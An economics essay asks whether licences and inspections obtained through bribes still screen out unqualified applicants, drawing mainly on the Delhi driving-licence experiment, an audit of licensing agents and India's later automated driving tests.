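# Do bribed approvals still screen? Field evidence from licences, inspections and audits

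## What an approval screens out and what a bribe can buy

Many activities are legal only after an official, or a private checker with the state's authority, approves them. A new driver needs a licence, a new block of flats needs an inspector's certificate, and in many cities an older car needs to pass a regular emissions test. These approvals are meant to let qualified applicants through and stop the rest, such as people who cannot drive, buildings that would collapse in an earthquake, and cars that pollute beyond the legal limit.

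In many places applicants can buy approvals. A purchased approval is one the applicant got by paying the approver, directly or through a go-between, on top of the official fee. Economists have disagreed since the 1960s about how much harm such payments do, and much of the disagreement is about what the payer gets for the money. A bribe that brings a driving licence forward by two weeks leaves the roads about as safe as before, but one that replaces the driving test may make them less safe. The same issue arises wherever a person must approve an AI system's proposed action before it takes effect, since someone could bribe that person to approve it.

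### Screening power

An applicant is qualified if he meets the standard that the approval exists to enforce, whatever his papers show. For a driving licence that means he can actually drive. The screening power of a check is then

screening power = (share of qualified applicants approved) − (share of unqualified applicants approved)

Medical statisticians use the same difference to grade diagnostic tests. A value of 1 means the check is perfect. Zero means it doesn't separate qualified people from unqualified ones, as when an office approves everyone, refuses everyone or decides by coin toss. The value falls below zero if unqualified people get through more often than qualified ones.

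Suppose 100 people apply for a driving licence and only 50 of them can drive. An honest but imperfect test passes 90% of those who can drive and 10% of those who cannot. So 50 people get licences, 5 of whom cannot drive, and screening power, the difference between the two pass rates, is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If everyone pays a bribe and the bribe guarantees a pass, all 100 get licences, 50 of whom cannot drive, and screening power is zero. If the bribe only shortens the wait, the same people get licences as under the honest test, some of them sooner, and screening power stays at 0.8.

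Real offices probably fall somewhere in between. If half of each group pay to skip the test and the rest take it honestly, 95% of the able and 55% of the unable are approved, and screening power is 0.4. But the unable are probably more likely to pay, because they have only a 10% chance of passing the test, compared with 90% for the able. If half of the unable pay and none of the able do, screening power drops to 0.35.

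The share of licence-holders who cannot drive depends on who applied as well as on the check, so testing licence-holders alone does not measure the damage. Under the honest test above, 10% of licence-holders could not drive. An office that passes everybody would produce the same 10% if only 10 of its 100 applicants could not drive. Telling these offices apart requires knowing something about the people who applied and did not get a licence.

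Screening power also leaves out how people respond to the check, and some people learn to drive because there is a test. *Does Corruption Produce Unsafe Drivers?* (Bertrand, Djankov and colleagues, 2006) notes that losing an effective test does not by itself put incompetent drivers on the road, but it lets people choose whatever level of skill suits them privately, while other road users bear part of the risk.

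### Four things the money can buy

A bribe can buy speed, relief from an unfair refusal, exemption from the test, or a false result. In the 100-applicant example, each has the following effect.

| What the money buys | Able approved (of 50) | Unable approved (of 50) | Screening power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (honest test, no bribes) | 45 | 5 | 0.8 |
| Speed | 45 | 5 | 0.8 |
| Relief for the 5 able people who failed | 50 | 5 | 0.9 |
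| Exemption, if everyone buys it | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| A false pass, if everyone who failed buys it | 50 | 50 | 0 |

Speed money is a bribe that buys a faster decision without changing the outcome. A bribe can also reverse an unfair refusal, which is why bribery can in principle raise screening power. The refusal may have been an honest mistake, or an official may have deliberately failed an able applicant to extract a bribe. Deliberate refusals make the check worse at screening, because able applicants who cannot or will not pay stay out.

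Russian has separate words for part of this distinction, according to Bardhan's economics survey *Corruption and Development* (1997). *Mzdoimstvo* is taking money to do what one should do anyway, and *likhoimstvo* is taking money to do what one should not. An outsider can rarely tell which has happened, because relief and a false result both turn a fail into a pass. An official who sells reversals to the 5 able people who failed can sell them just as easily to the 45 unable ones.

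Exempting an applicant from a test and falsifying the result have the same effect on screening power, but they differ in what the official knows. Guriev's 2004 theoretical paper, *Red tape and corruption*, treats them as separate kinds of bribery. An official may take money to reduce testing, or may carry out the test and take money to conceal the result. Only the official who carries out the test learns how bad the applicant is and could set the bribe accordingly.

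### The argument that bribery only greases the wheels

Bardhan traces the case for bribery to Nathaniel Leff and the political scientist Samuel Huntington. Leff argued in 1964 that when a government has decided wrongly, corruption may well lead to a better outcome. Huntington argued in 1968 that a rigid, over-centralised bureaucracy is even worse for growth if it is honest. The argument has some merit. If a country requires forty permits to open a bakery and thirty-eight of them protect nobody, an official who waves bakers through for a bribe is undoing a mistake that parliament may take decades to correct.

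Bribery can also allocate contracts efficiently. If firms compete for a government contract by offering bribes, the firm with the lowest costs can afford the largest bribe, so it wins the contract, as it would in an honest auction. Bardhan cites models in which the lowest-cost firm wins even when the bidders do not know one another's costs. The official still keeps money that should have gone to the treasury.

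*An Equilibrium Queuing Model of Bribery* (Lui 1985) models the speed-money version mathematically. Customers queue for a gift worth P. Each has his own value of time, v, and chooses a bribe, x, which puts him ahead of everyone who paid less. He chooses x to maximize P − x − vW(x), where W(x) is the expected queuing time for someone who pays x. In equilibrium, the people whose time is worth most pay most and go first. For a given number of people in the queue, this order minimizes the total value of the time spent waiting.

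The economist Gunnar Myrdal had already objected, citing an Indian government committee, that officials who can sell speed will create delay in order to sell more of it. Lui replied that an official who works too slowly loses customers, starting with those who value their time most and therefore pay the most. An earlier version of his paper, *An Equilibrium Queueing Model of Bribery* (Lui 1983), shows that if values of time are spread evenly across customers, bribe income peaks at the slowest pace at which everybody still joins the queue. Once bribes came in, an official who had been slower than that would speed up and one who had been faster would slow down, so Myrdal is right some of the time even on Lui's assumptions.

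More important for screening, the model contains no unqualified applicants. Every customer who waits his turn receives the same gift, and the server has no reason to refuse any of them. The model therefore cannot show what happens when unqualified applicants pay.

Surveys of firms give the theory little support even on speed. Kaufmann and Wei (1999), in *Does "Grease Money" Speed Up the Wheels of Commerce?*, found that firms reporting more bribery also reported more management time spent with officials, and that this held among firms within the same country. They explain this much as Myrdal would, by arguing that officials can tailor the harassment to what each firm will bear. But their main survey asked firms to rate bribery on a scale, and they had to assume that the rating reflected what the firm itself paid. A manager who is fed up with officials might well exaggerate both the bribery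 and the time spent with them.

A later comparison is harder to dismiss on those grounds. In Brookings' *Does Bribery Speed Up Bureaucracy?*, Rijkers describes work with Caroline Freund and Mary Hallward-Driemeier on firms in 107 countries. Firms that officials asked for bribes waited about 1.5 times as long as other firms for construction permits, operating licences and electrical connections. The study also compared the same firm's waits across different applications. But not every firm that was asked necessarily paid, and some may have waited longer because they refused. The dispute continues, and Méon (2025), in the encyclopedia chapter *Grease-the-wheels hypothesis*, reviews both sides and the difficulty of testing either.

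The better reply to Leff and Huntington, which doesn't depend on waiting times, is that the effect of a bribe depends on which rule it bends. Bertrand and colleagues give the example of a driving licence office. Some of its rules matter little to the wider public, such as handling applications in the order they arrive, but the driving test matters a great deal. If thirty-eight of forty permits are useless, there is a good argument for bribing one's way past those thirty-eight, but it doesn't extend to the other two, and an official who sells all forty has no particular reason to hold those two back.

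### How the official's task shapes the corruption

In *Corruption*, a handbook chapter, Banerjee, Hanna and Mullainathan (2012) offer a way to predict when officials who sell approvals will give them to the wrong people. They define corruption as an official breaking a rule for private gain, and ask why the government made a rule that it could expect officials to break. In their model, an official hands out places to applicants who differ in how much society gains from giving them a place, how much they want it, and how much they can pay.

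Sometimes the applicants who would pay the most are also the ones the public would want approved. An efficient road builder makes more from a contract than an inefficient one, so he can bid more for it. Selling the contract to the highest bidder therefore selects the efficient builder, and has positive screening power even without a test. Driving licences may be the opposite case. If bad drivers want a licence more than good drivers do, because the police are more likely to stop them, then selling to the highest bidder favours the people the licence should exclude. The chapter raises this only as a possibility, and it need not hold for every bad driver. To exclude bad drivers, the government orders a test. Testing takes effort and turns away people who would have paid, so an official who does not much fear punishment skips the test and sells the licence.

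On this view, the temptation to sell test results is built into the official's role. Officials run tests where willingness to pay is a poor guide to merit, which is also where selling the results does the most damage. The effect of selling jobs is less clear. Better candidates may have more to gain from a post, so quality could rise with willingness to pay, though the chapter assumes that everyone faces the same limit on what they can pay up front.

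A corrupt check could also screen applicants if the official charged worse ones more. Suppose a licence is worth 100 to every applicant, and the official charges a good driver 20, a poor driver 60 and a hopeless driver 150. The hopeless driver will not pay, so he gets no licence. For this to happen, the official must know how well each applicant drives and be willing to turn down the 100 that the hopeless driver would have paid. That makes sense only if approving hopeless drivers harms or troubles the official in some additional way, such as through a real risk of dismissal after a crash or a bad conscience.

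Prices of this shape would resemble a well-designed fine. In remarks reported in Columbia Law School's *The Economics of Corruption*, the economist Benjamin Olken said fines and taxes can make people face the costs they impose on others, and corruption can undo this effect. A study of Indonesian truckers by Barron and Olken, summarised by Banerjee and colleagues, shows how. Truckers could pay at each checkpoint or make a single payment to a go-between in the city where the trip began. The single payment was the same whatever the truck carried, and only truckers with the most overloaded trucks chose it. The total bribe therefore levelled off as the load grew, whereas a well-designed fine would have risen faster and faster.

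### Why good evidence is scarce

People who pay or take bribes have reasons to keep quiet. Banerjee and colleagues describe a survey in Uganda in which a trusted employers' association asked each firm what similar firms typically paid, so that no firm had to admit to paying bribes itself. General opinion is a poor measure of corruption. When Olken compared villagers' views of a road project with the money missing from it, a 10% rise in missing spending went with a rise of just 0.8% in the chance that a villager believed there was any corruption.

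To judge whether an approval screens applicants, an independent measure of their true quality is arguably more important than knowing who paid a bribe. This measure has to come from outside the approval process, because the office's own records show only who passed, and it is the pass that is in doubt. Bertrand and colleagues gave new licence-holders in Delhi a surprise driving test, but few researchers have been able to do anything similar. Even a check that fails to separate qualified from unqualified applicants may not be corrupt, since an overworked or incompetent official can approve the wrong people without taking a bribe.

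Experiments deserve the most trust on questions of cause. If researchers assign people to groups randomly, the groups start out alike on average. A later difference between them comes from the treatment or from chance, and researchers can calculate how likely chance alone is to produce a difference that large. But the result comes from one place and time. Randomising applicants also doesn't randomise how honest the officials are, so researchers may have no honest office to compare with.

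Researchers can use statistics to infer misconduct from records. Fisman and Wei, whose study Banerjee and colleagues discuss, compared Hong Kong's recorded exports to China with China's recorded imports from Hong Kong. Sloppy bookkeeping could explain a gap between the two, but it would not easily explain why the gap was larger for goods that closely resembled something with a lower tax. Such an argument can be convincing about a whole trade without establishing whether any particular shipment was misreported, and its strength depends on which innocent explanations the researchers have ruled out.

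A conviction is among the firmest evidence in this field that a particular official took money for a particular approval, but it is a poor guide to how often that happens. Prosecutors catch officials who were careless or whom somebody informed on, and a court has little reason to establish how many honest passes the same office issued or how the paying applicants would have done on the test.

Correlations across countries are the weakest of these kinds of evidence. Corrupt countries differ from cleaner ones in wealth, courts and many other ways that could produce the same outcome, and corruption scores usually measure opinion. Banerjee and colleagues point out that Brazil, Burkina Faso, Morocco, Saudi Arabia and Thailand all had the same score in Transparency International's 2008 index. No one could tell from that score whether a bribe in any of the five buys a shorter queue or a licence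 for someone who cannot drive.

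## Driving licences in Delhi: who got one and who could drive

The best evidence on whether a corrupt licensing office still screens applicants comes from Delhi. Between October 2004 and April 2005, the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's private-sector arm, followed 822 men as they applied for a car licence, and gave the successful ones a surprise driving test. It also offered some of the men cash for getting a licence quickly and others free driving lessons, to see whether eagerness or skill would do more to help them get a licence.

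The results appear in a 2006 working paper by Bertrand and colleagues and in a journal article, *Obtaining a Driver's License in India*, by Bertrand, Djankov and colleagues (2007). Some of the figures differ considerably between the two, apparently because they cover different groups of men.

### The official route

An applicant had to be at least 18 and apply at the Regional Transport Office for his own police district, one of nine in the city. He first needed a learner's licence, which let him practise under a licensed driver's supervision. To get it, he handed in proof of age and residence, a photograph and a medical certificate, and paid Rs 360 (about $8). He then took a colour-blindness test and answered 20 multiple-choice questions on road signs and traffic rules. If he passed, the office issued the licence the same day.

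A learner could apply for the permanent licence between 30 and 180 days after getting the learner's licence. This required more paperwork, another Rs 90 and a road test at the transport office. Anyone who failed had to wait seven days before trying again. An applicant who followed the rules and passed everything first time would have paid Rs 450 in total and had his licence in about a month.

### Three groups of applicants

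From June to November 2004, recruiters stood outside four of the nine offices and approached men who wanted their first licence. They left out women because every woman in a pilot study had dropped out, compared with 40% of the men. The recruits were 24 years old on average, and about half were students. About 88% had driven a two-wheeler and 23% had driven a car, but only 3% had a two-wheeler licence.

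At an opening session the team assigned each man at random to one of three groups.

- The comparison group (202 men) had only to get a licence and come back to describe how they did it.
- The bonus group (295 men) had the same task, but would earn an extra Rs 2,000 if the permanent licence came within 31 days of the learner's licence. That was more than a third of the average monthly salary among the men with jobs.
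- The lessons group (325 men) could take up to 15 free half-hour driving lessons, starting immediately.

Everyone received Rs 200 at the start and a promise of Rs 800 for completing the final survey.

The bonus made men want the licence more but didn't teach them to drive, while the lessons made them better drivers without giving them any special reason to hurry. If the transport offices were testing properly, the lessons should have helped men get licences a great deal, and the bonus should have helped mainly by encouraging men to apply and to learn. The bonus would have covered the cost of learning, which Bertrand and colleagues put in their working paper at about Rs 1,000 in fees plus 20 hours of a man's time, worth another Rs 800.

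### The surprise test

When a man got his permanent licence, the team invited him to a final session, interviewed him, and then asked him to take a surprise driving test. An accredited driving school that had not given any of the free lessons ran the test, and the examiners did not know which group each man was in.

The test began with questions about the car. Each man had to tell the accelerator from the brake, show where the clutch was and describe the gears. Anyone who got any of these wrong failed automatically, and the examiner refused to take him on the road. The others went for a drive and earned points for tasks such as starting the car, changing gear, using the indicators, turning and parking.

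A licensed driver who failed automatically therefore did not know what the main controls did. A man could avoid automatic failure and still drive badly, so the failure rates probably understate how many licence-holders were unfit to drive. The Rs 800 payment did not depend on the result, so some men may not have tried very hard, but identifying the controls takes little effort. The test did pick up real differences in skill, since the lessons group scored more than one standard deviation above the comparison group.

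### Who got a licence

In the working paper, 65% of the bonus group got a permanent licence, compared with 48% of the lessons group and 39% of the comparison group. The rest of the table covers only the men who got a licence and came back for the final session. There, the figures for the bonus and lessons groups are the comparison group's average plus an estimated difference, adjusted for religion, marital status, earlier driving experience and the session each man attended.

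| Working paper (2006) | Comparison | Bonus | Lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got a permanent licence | 39% | 65% | 48% |
| *Among licence-holders:* | | | |
| Days from learner's to permanent licence | 48 | 30 | 53 |
| Taught to drive by nobody | 49% | 77% | 20% |
| Not confident of their driving | 23% | 39% | 16% |
| Failed the surprise test automatically | 61% | 69% | 11% |

The bonus led men to get their licences about 18 days sooner on average than the comparison group, in almost exactly the legal minimum time. More of them also tried for a learner's licence (84%, against 63% of the comparison group). Among the men who tried and whom the team could trace, the bonus group's success rate was still 17 percentage points higher.

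The bonus group did not get their licences by learning to drive. More than three-quarters of the group's licence-holders said that nobody had taught them, and more than two-thirds failed the surprise test automatically. By chance, more of the bonus group had driven a car before the study (35%, compared with 25% of the comparison group and 11% of the lessons group). That should have helped the bonus group on the test and hurt the lessons group.

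Most of the lessons group could drive by the end. About 60% of its licence-holders took the free lessons, attending 12 on average. Oddly, those who skipped the lessons must have done fairly well too. Even if they accounted for every automatic failure in the group, only about 28% of them would have failed, less than half the comparison group's rate. Presumably many of them could already drive or had a relative to teach them, though few men in the group had driven a car before the study.

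Despite their skill, the lessons group did not get licences any faster, and may not have got many more. Among men who tried to get a licence and could be traced, the lessons group succeeded only 5 percentage points more often than the comparison group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Why the published figures differ

The published results look rather different. Quartz's *Indians bribe their way through driving tests*, an excerpt from a book on corruption in India, reports that over 70% of the bonus group and 48% of the comparison group got licences, and gives the bonus deadline as 32 days, not 31. Banerjee and colleagues, two of whom worked on the experiment, report that the bonus group were 42 percentage points more likely to have a licence within 32 days and paid about 50% more. This group were also 13% more likely to skip the official driving test and 18% more likely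 to get a licence without being able to drive.

In the working paper, by contrast, licence-holders in the bonus group spent only Rs 16 more than the comparison group's average of Rs 1,127. They were slightly less likely to have skipped the official test, and their automatic failure rate was 8 percentage points higher.

The choice of denominator can explain most of the difference between the working paper's figures and the published ones. The working paper's figures on spending, testing and skill cover only men who got a licence. If we instead count every man who completed a closing survey, and treat those without a licence as having spent nothing, the comparison group has 156 men and the bonus group has 269, and the recalculated figures are very close to the published ones.

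| Bonus group relative to comparison group | Working paper, licence-holders only | Working paper, recounted over all men surveyed at the end | Published article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got a licence | – | 70% against 47% | over 70% against 48% |
| Licensed without taking the official test | 6 points less often | 12 points more often | 13 more often |
| Licensed but unable to operate a car | 8 points more often | about 20 points more often | 18 more often |
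| Average spending | 1% more | 50% more | about 50% more |

The recount is only an inference about how the published figures were produced, but four close matches are unlikely to be a coincidence. It also suggests that the 13% and 18% are percentage points. If so, more of the eager men went through the same corrupt process, so the group as a whole paid more and ended up with more unskilled licence-holders. Individually, the licence-holders among them would not have paid more than other licence-holders or been more likely to skip the test.

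The working paper plays down the lessons group's advantage, while the published article's abstract states that both the bonus and lessons groups were more likely than the comparison group to get licences. In the recount, among the men surveyed at the end, 60% of the lessons group had a licence, compared with 47% of the comparison group. This gap is large enough to report, though smaller than the one the bonus produced.

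### What the random assignment shows

Random assignment made the three full groups comparable, but not the licence-holders within them, who were a selected part of each group. Comparing their automatic failure rates, 69% and 61%, is therefore less reliable than it looks, and the 8-point difference is also small enough to be chance. The published 18-point difference is better evidence because it compares the shares of each full group who ended up both licensed and unable to operate a car.

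In the working paper's counts, about 44 of every 100 men assigned to the bonus group came to the final session with a licence but failed the test automatically because they did not know the car's basic controls, compared with about 22 of every 100 in the comparison group. The bonus group had about 27 more tested licence-holders per 100 men, so roughly four in five of the extra licences went to men who did not know the controls.

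This shows that wanting a licence more raised an applicant's chance of getting one, even without more driving skill. It does not measure the effect of paying a bribe, because the researchers did not randomly assign who would pay and had no honest group for comparison. Licence-holders in the comparison group spent more than twice the official fees on average, and 78% of them used a licensing agent, a private go-between who obtains a licence for a fee. The experiment compares very eager applicants with ordinary ones at offices where most successful applicants in both groups were paying.

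Banerjee and colleagues point out that a bonus would lower the average skill of licence-holders even at an honest office, because more bad drivers would apply and a few would pass. They treat the fall in testing as the evidence of corruption, since an honest office would have no reason to test less. But if the recount is right, that fall reflects the larger number of licences in the bonus group, and each licence-holder was about as likely as before to have skipped the test.

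The comparison group provides stronger evidence. In the working paper, 70% of its licence-holders had never taken the legally required road test. Overworked or incompetent examiners might test drivers badly, but that doesn't explain why most successful applicants took no test.

### How much screening was left

The study has too little data on unsuccessful applicants to calculate screening power directly. Of the 71 men who got a learner's licence but no permanent one, 26 returned for the surprise test. Only 5 of these were from the comparison group, and 2 of the 5 failed automatically. That is a lower failure rate than among licence-holders in the comparison group, but 5 men are far too few to show that the office was favouring bad drivers. Nobody tested the men who never got a learner's licence.

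The lessons allow another rough estimate of the test's screening power. Among licence-holders, 89% of the lessons group could answer the basic questions about the car, compared with 39% of the comparison group, a difference of 50 percentage points. If the lessons raised ability by about as much among applicants generally, a test with a screening power of 0.8, like the honest but imperfect one in the earlier example, would have given the lessons group a licence rate about 40 percentage points higher. The actual difference was between 5 and 12 points, depending on whether one counts the men who tried or all those surveyed at the end. That implies a screening power of roughly 0.1 to 0.25.

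I would not put much weight on the exact number. The lessons may have raised ability by less among men who never got a licence, in which case the true figure is higher. But the lessons group was also somewhat more likely to apply (70% tried for a learner's licence, against 63% of the comparison group), and that part of the difference is not due to screening by the office. Even so, it is hard to conclude from these results that the driving test came close to working.

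### Missing men and missing crashes

The team lost track of 13.4% of the comparison group and 15.4% of the lessons group, but only 4.4% of the bonus group, who had more money to come back for. If many of the missing men had got licences, the bonus group's lead in getting licences might not be real.

Bertrand and colleagues tested this by assuming that the missing men in the other two groups got licences at the bonus group's rate of 65%, and that none of the missing bonus men got one. This raised the licence rate to 45% in the comparison group and 54% in the lessons group. Their calculation seems to leave out a few known licence-holders who skipped the final session, and including them gives 48% and 58%. If every missing man in those two groups had a licence, the rates would be 52% and 63%. The bonus group therefore stays ahead of the comparison group under any assumption about the missing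 men, but its lead over the lessons group could shrink to almost nothing.

The finding about unskilled drivers also holds up. Even if every missing man in the comparison group had a licence and could not drive, and the five known licence-holders there who skipped the surprise test could not drive either, unskilled licence-holders would make up about 38% of that group, still less than the 44% in the bonus group.

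Other limits are harder to adjust for. The results cover only men, and women may have had a different experience at the same offices. To limit dropout, the team also turned away anyone whose phone number it could not verify, along with a few men who were rude or rowdy. The comparison group knew they were due Rs 800, so they may have spent more on getting a licence than they otherwise would have. That would affect how common payment for licences appears in the study more than the differences between the groups.

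The study also has no data on crashes. The surprise test measured what men knew soon after getting a licence, and some who failed may have learned to drive before taking a car out. Refusing them a licence might not have kept them off the road, since many had already driven two-wheelers without one. Quartz cites a comparison by James O'Malley in which countries with a weaker rule of law had more road deaths per person, but this correlation is little help in estimating how many deaths come from licences sold to people who cannot drive.

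## Licensing agents in Delhi: which rules money could bend

Of the 409 men who got a licence in the Delhi study and came back for the final session, only 7 (about 2%) had bribed an official directly. More than 70% hired a licensing agent instead, and Bertrand and colleagues traced nearly all the spending above the official fees to the agents' charges. What a bribe could buy in Delhi therefore depended mostly on what licensing agents could arrange.

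Licensing agents worked illegally, at least technically, but they were easy to find. They approached 86% of the men who eventually got a licence. In another Indian city, one of the researchers asked a rickshaw driver to take her to the place to get a driving licence, and he took her straight to an agent.

### What the fee bought

The clearest comparison is among the men who had neither a bonus nor free lessons (the comparison group). These are the averages for those who got a licence.

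| | No licensing agent | Licensing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending | Rs 563 | Rs 1,283 |
| Time at the transport office | 306 minutes | 178 minutes |
| Officials spoken to | 7.7 | 3.9 |
| Days from learner's to permanent licence | 54 | 46 |
| Took the official road test | 94% | 12% |
| Failed the surprise test automatically | 31% | 69% |

Most people who hired licensing agents were paying to avoid the road test rather than to save time. Clients clearly got licences without taking the test. The agents also saved them about two hours, but the men in the study earned about Rs 40 an hour on average, so that time was worth about Rs 80, and the agents cost several hundred rupees more than that. The eight-day difference in waiting time could easily be due to chance.

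Only about 16 licence-holders in the comparison group got their licences without an agent, so the 38-point gap in failure rates is imprecise, though too large to attribute to chance. The men were also not randomly assigned to agents. Those who could not drive may have sought out an agent, or those who had hired one may have seen no point in learning. In either case, unskilled drivers got licences, which rules out the idea that examiners excused only applicants who obviously drove well.

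The researchers never saw a licensing agent hand money to an official, so their evidence of bribery is indirect. Examiners excused the agents' clients from a compulsory test, and in a later audit of the agents, described below, the agents said in 81% of conversations that they would handle all the bribes. An agent might say that to justify his fee, but it is hard to see why examiners would have favoured his clients without being paid. Bertrand and colleagues suggest that officials preferred to deal through agents because taking cash at the office is conspicuous and an angry applicant might report it.

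### How the official test treated those who took it

Some men started without a licensing agent and took the official test. For these men, Bertrand and colleagues counted as a success anyone who took the test only once and never turned to an agent. Among those who later passed the basic questions in the surprise test, 65% had succeeded. Among those who later failed them, 74% had. Treating the first group as qualified and the second as unqualified gives

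screening power = 0.65 − 0.74 = −0.09

On this estimate, not knowing a car's basic controls slightly improved a man's chances, but that is almost certainly noise. The published percentages imply that the calculation included roughly 97 men who knew the controls and 36 who did not. With numbers that small, the true figure could plausibly lie between about −0.26 and +0.08.

The sample also includes only men who eventually got a licence. It leaves out those who could not drive, failed the official test and gave up, so it overstates the success rate of unqualified drivers. The possible effect is limited. Of the men who got a learner's licence but no permanent one, 45 never took the surprise test. If all 45 were unable to drive, and if they and the roughly 8 others in this group who failed the surprise test had all failed the official test too, screening power would rise to about 0.35. Even this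 deliberately generous assumption leaves the test far short of the honest test's 0.8 in the earlier example.

Some men who knew the controls may still have driven badly and deserved to fail the official test. That would help explain why only 65% of them succeeded, but not why 74% of the men who did not know the controls succeeded.

The results for the free lessons support the same conclusion. Among men who started alone and took the official test, only 12% of the lessons group later failed the surprise test automatically, compared with 35% of the comparison group and 44% of the bonus group. Yet the three groups passed the official test at similar rates (68%, 65% and 67% respectively). Attentive examiners should have noticed a difference in skill that large.

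### Deliberate or careless?

Bertrand and colleagues think examiners deliberately failed applicants. An applicant who failed could hire a licensing agent instead of waiting seven days to retake the test, and officials presumably took a share of the agent's fee. If examiners fail people regardless of skill, both good and bad drivers have a reason to pay.

Laziness among examiners does not fit the facts very well. They tested nearly everyone who came without an agent, which is more work than passing them without a test. Once an examiner is in the car, it takes little extra effort to notice that the driver can't drive.

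Incompetence is harder to rule out. An examiner with no training and no marking scheme might pass or fail people arbitrarily, which would send business to licensing agents even if no one intended it. Deliberate failing is also hard to explain, as Bertrand and colleagues acknowledge, because an examiner who fails an applicant risks a complaint, while the bribe that follows may go to a colleague. The examiner therefore gains from failing people arbitrarily only if the officials collude or care about one another's income, and the study has no evidence on how they divided the money.

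The men's own accounts partly support the deliberate reading. Among those who started alone and then switched to a licensing agent, 42% of the lessons group said they switched because they had failed the written or road test, compared with 33% of the bonus group and 13% of the comparison group. So failure did push capable drivers towards agents. But about 30% of all switchers blamed confusion about the process, and most switchers in the comparison group had never taken the road test.

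Fewer than one in ten of the men who started alone took the road test more than once, which is also a little odd. If a good driver has a 65% chance of passing each time, he needs about one and a half attempts on average, which adds less than four days to his wait. A licensing agent cost an extra Rs 720, or about 18 hours' wages. Maybe the men did not know the odds, or they assumed the examiner would go on failing them until they paid.

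Whether examiners are careless or unwilling to screen drivers makes no difference to how well licensing screens them, but it matters for reform. Training might improve a careless examiner, but it would do nothing about one who can already tell good drivers from bad and doesn't want to screen them.

### The audit of licensing agents

After the main study, the International Finance Corporation sent 6 actors to 224 licensing agents in Delhi. The actors were college-aged Hindu men of similar build and dress, so that agents would react to the request rather than the person. Each actor followed one of six scripts, chosen at random each day. He got an opening price, explained his difficulty, and recorded whether the agent could still get him a licence and for how much.

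| What the actor told the agent | Agents who could help | Average final price |
|---|---|---|
| He can drive and has all the papers | (baseline) | Rs 1,278 |
| He cannot drive and has no time to learn | 100% | Rs 1,341 |
| He has no proof of age | 81% | Rs 1,607 |
| He has no proof of residence | 50% | Rs 2,563 |
| He needs the licence in under 30 days | 8% | Rs 1,975 |
| He cannot come back to the office in person | 5% | Rs 1,595 |

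Every agent who heard that the client could not drive was willing to take him on, for about Rs 60 more than usual, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The surcharge looks closer to Rs 100 when each final price is compared with the opening quote, because the baseline actors bargained their price down a little while those who could not drive ended up slightly above the first quote. Either amount is small next to the nearly Rs 1,300 that agents added for a missing proof of residence, and would have put off hardly any bad drivers.

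With about 37 agents per script, the prices in the last two rows come from only two or three agents each and deserve little weight. The actors also recorded only what agents promised and never bought a licence. But an agent inclined to exaggerate would presumably have exaggerated about missing papers too. The promises also match the main study, in which agents' clients rarely took the test and even the bonus group waited about 30 days.

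### Why some rules held

Bertrand and colleagues explain the pattern by verifiability, meaning how easily a superior or outsider can later check that an applicant met a requirement. A superior who opens a file can check it for proof of age and residence, and can compare the dates on the two licences. The file doesn't show whether the applicant could drive, and nobody is likely to find out unless he has an accident. On this account, officials let applicants pay to avoid showing they could drive because nobody could catch them doing it, although this was the only requirement that protected other road users.

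The explanation also depends on the superiors being at least partly honest. If they had taken a full share of the bribes, what they could see in the file would not have mattered, and agents could have sold a way around any rule. Half of the agents turned away a client without proof of residence, which suggests that collusion did not extend to every level.

This account is plausible, but it was devised after the fact to fit five rules in one city, and other explanations fit some of those rules about as well. The office took the applicant's photograph itself, so it was almost physically impossible to get a licence for a client who would not come in. Missing documents may simply have cost money to forge. Residence determined which office an applicant had to use, and an agent with friends in one office may have been reluctant to take applicants from another. If the penalty for certifying a false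 identity was heavier than for a sham driving test, officials would have avoided it even if the two were equally easy to detect.

Agents charged men who could not drive the same price as men who could because exemption from the driving test was part of the standard package. Only 12% of clients took the test. Both groups were therefore buying the same service, and the office usually had no opportunity to learn which clients could drive.

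A change in how easily superiors could check the driving test, with the other rules left alone, would favour verifiability over these alternatives. India has since tried something similar.

### Automated tests since the study

Many Indian states have been replacing the examiner's judgement with automated tracks, where cameras and sensors record the drive and a computer scores it. In Delhi the work began with a 2017 agreement between the city's government and the carmaker Maruti Suzuki, which says all of the city's driving tests were computerised by May 2023 (Maruti Suzuki, 2023). Other places are well behind. In the northern city of Prayagraj, a new automated centre was taking applicants in September 2026, and the inspector there said some were reluctant to attempt the test for fear of failing (Hindustan Times, *Driving tests go hi-tech with automated centre in Prayagraj*, 2026). Telangana,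 the state around Hyderabad, only laid the foundation stone for its first such station in December 2026 (Srinivas, *Ponnam Lays Foundation Stone for First Automated Driving Testing Station in Nagole*, 2026).

Pass rates have dropped wherever figures are available. In Delhi, one set of figures comes from Maruti Suzuki, and LatestLaws (2019) gives government figures for the first three centres. Deccan Chronicle's *Automated driving tests raise safety standards; pass rate falls* gives figures for the southern city of Tirupati, and The Tribune's *Punjab* gives them for a pilot in Mohali.

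| Place | Passed before | Passed after |
|---|---|---|
| Delhi (company figures) | 84% in 2018 | about 34% at first, 64% by 2023 |
| Delhi, first three centres | 84% | 51% |
| Tirupati | 80% | 46% |
| Mohali, car applicants | nearly 90%, on an older automated track | 40% |

These falls show that the tests became harder to pass, but not that they screened better. A 34% pass rate could result equally from approving the third of applicants who could drive or from approving a third at random. In Nellore, near Tirupati, no car applicant passed in the early weeks, according to Deccan Chronicle, so the test there did not separate good drivers from bad ones. Maruti Suzuki credits the later recovery in Delhi's pass rate to better-prepared candidates. That may be right, but the rate would also rise if licensing agents were learning how to get applicants past the machines. An independent test of new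 licence-holders, like the surprise test of 2004–05, could distinguish between these explanations, but no such test accompanies any of these figures.

There is evidence that sales continued after Delhi's first tracks opened. In 2020, India's Central Bureau of Investigation opened a case against unnamed officials in the city's transport offices. According to NDTV, it alleged that go-betweens were charging Rs 37,000 for a licence without a driving test. That is nearly 30 times the usual price in the audit, far more than inflation would explain, and might mean that such licences had become much harder to supply. But this was one investigation that began with one complainant, so it is weak evidence of the going rate.

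Evidence from Punjab shows more precisely how sellers adapted. The state's automated tracks, dating from 2016, recorded the drive but did not verify who was driving. The Tribune reported that investigators found agents and officials had been filing old test videos under new applicants' names and sending in proxy drivers. At the Phillaur track, every applicant passed between September 2024 and February 2025. The Mohali pilot added iris scans to stop substitutes but also scored the driving more strictly, so we cannot tell how much of the fall in its pass rate came from keeping proxies out.

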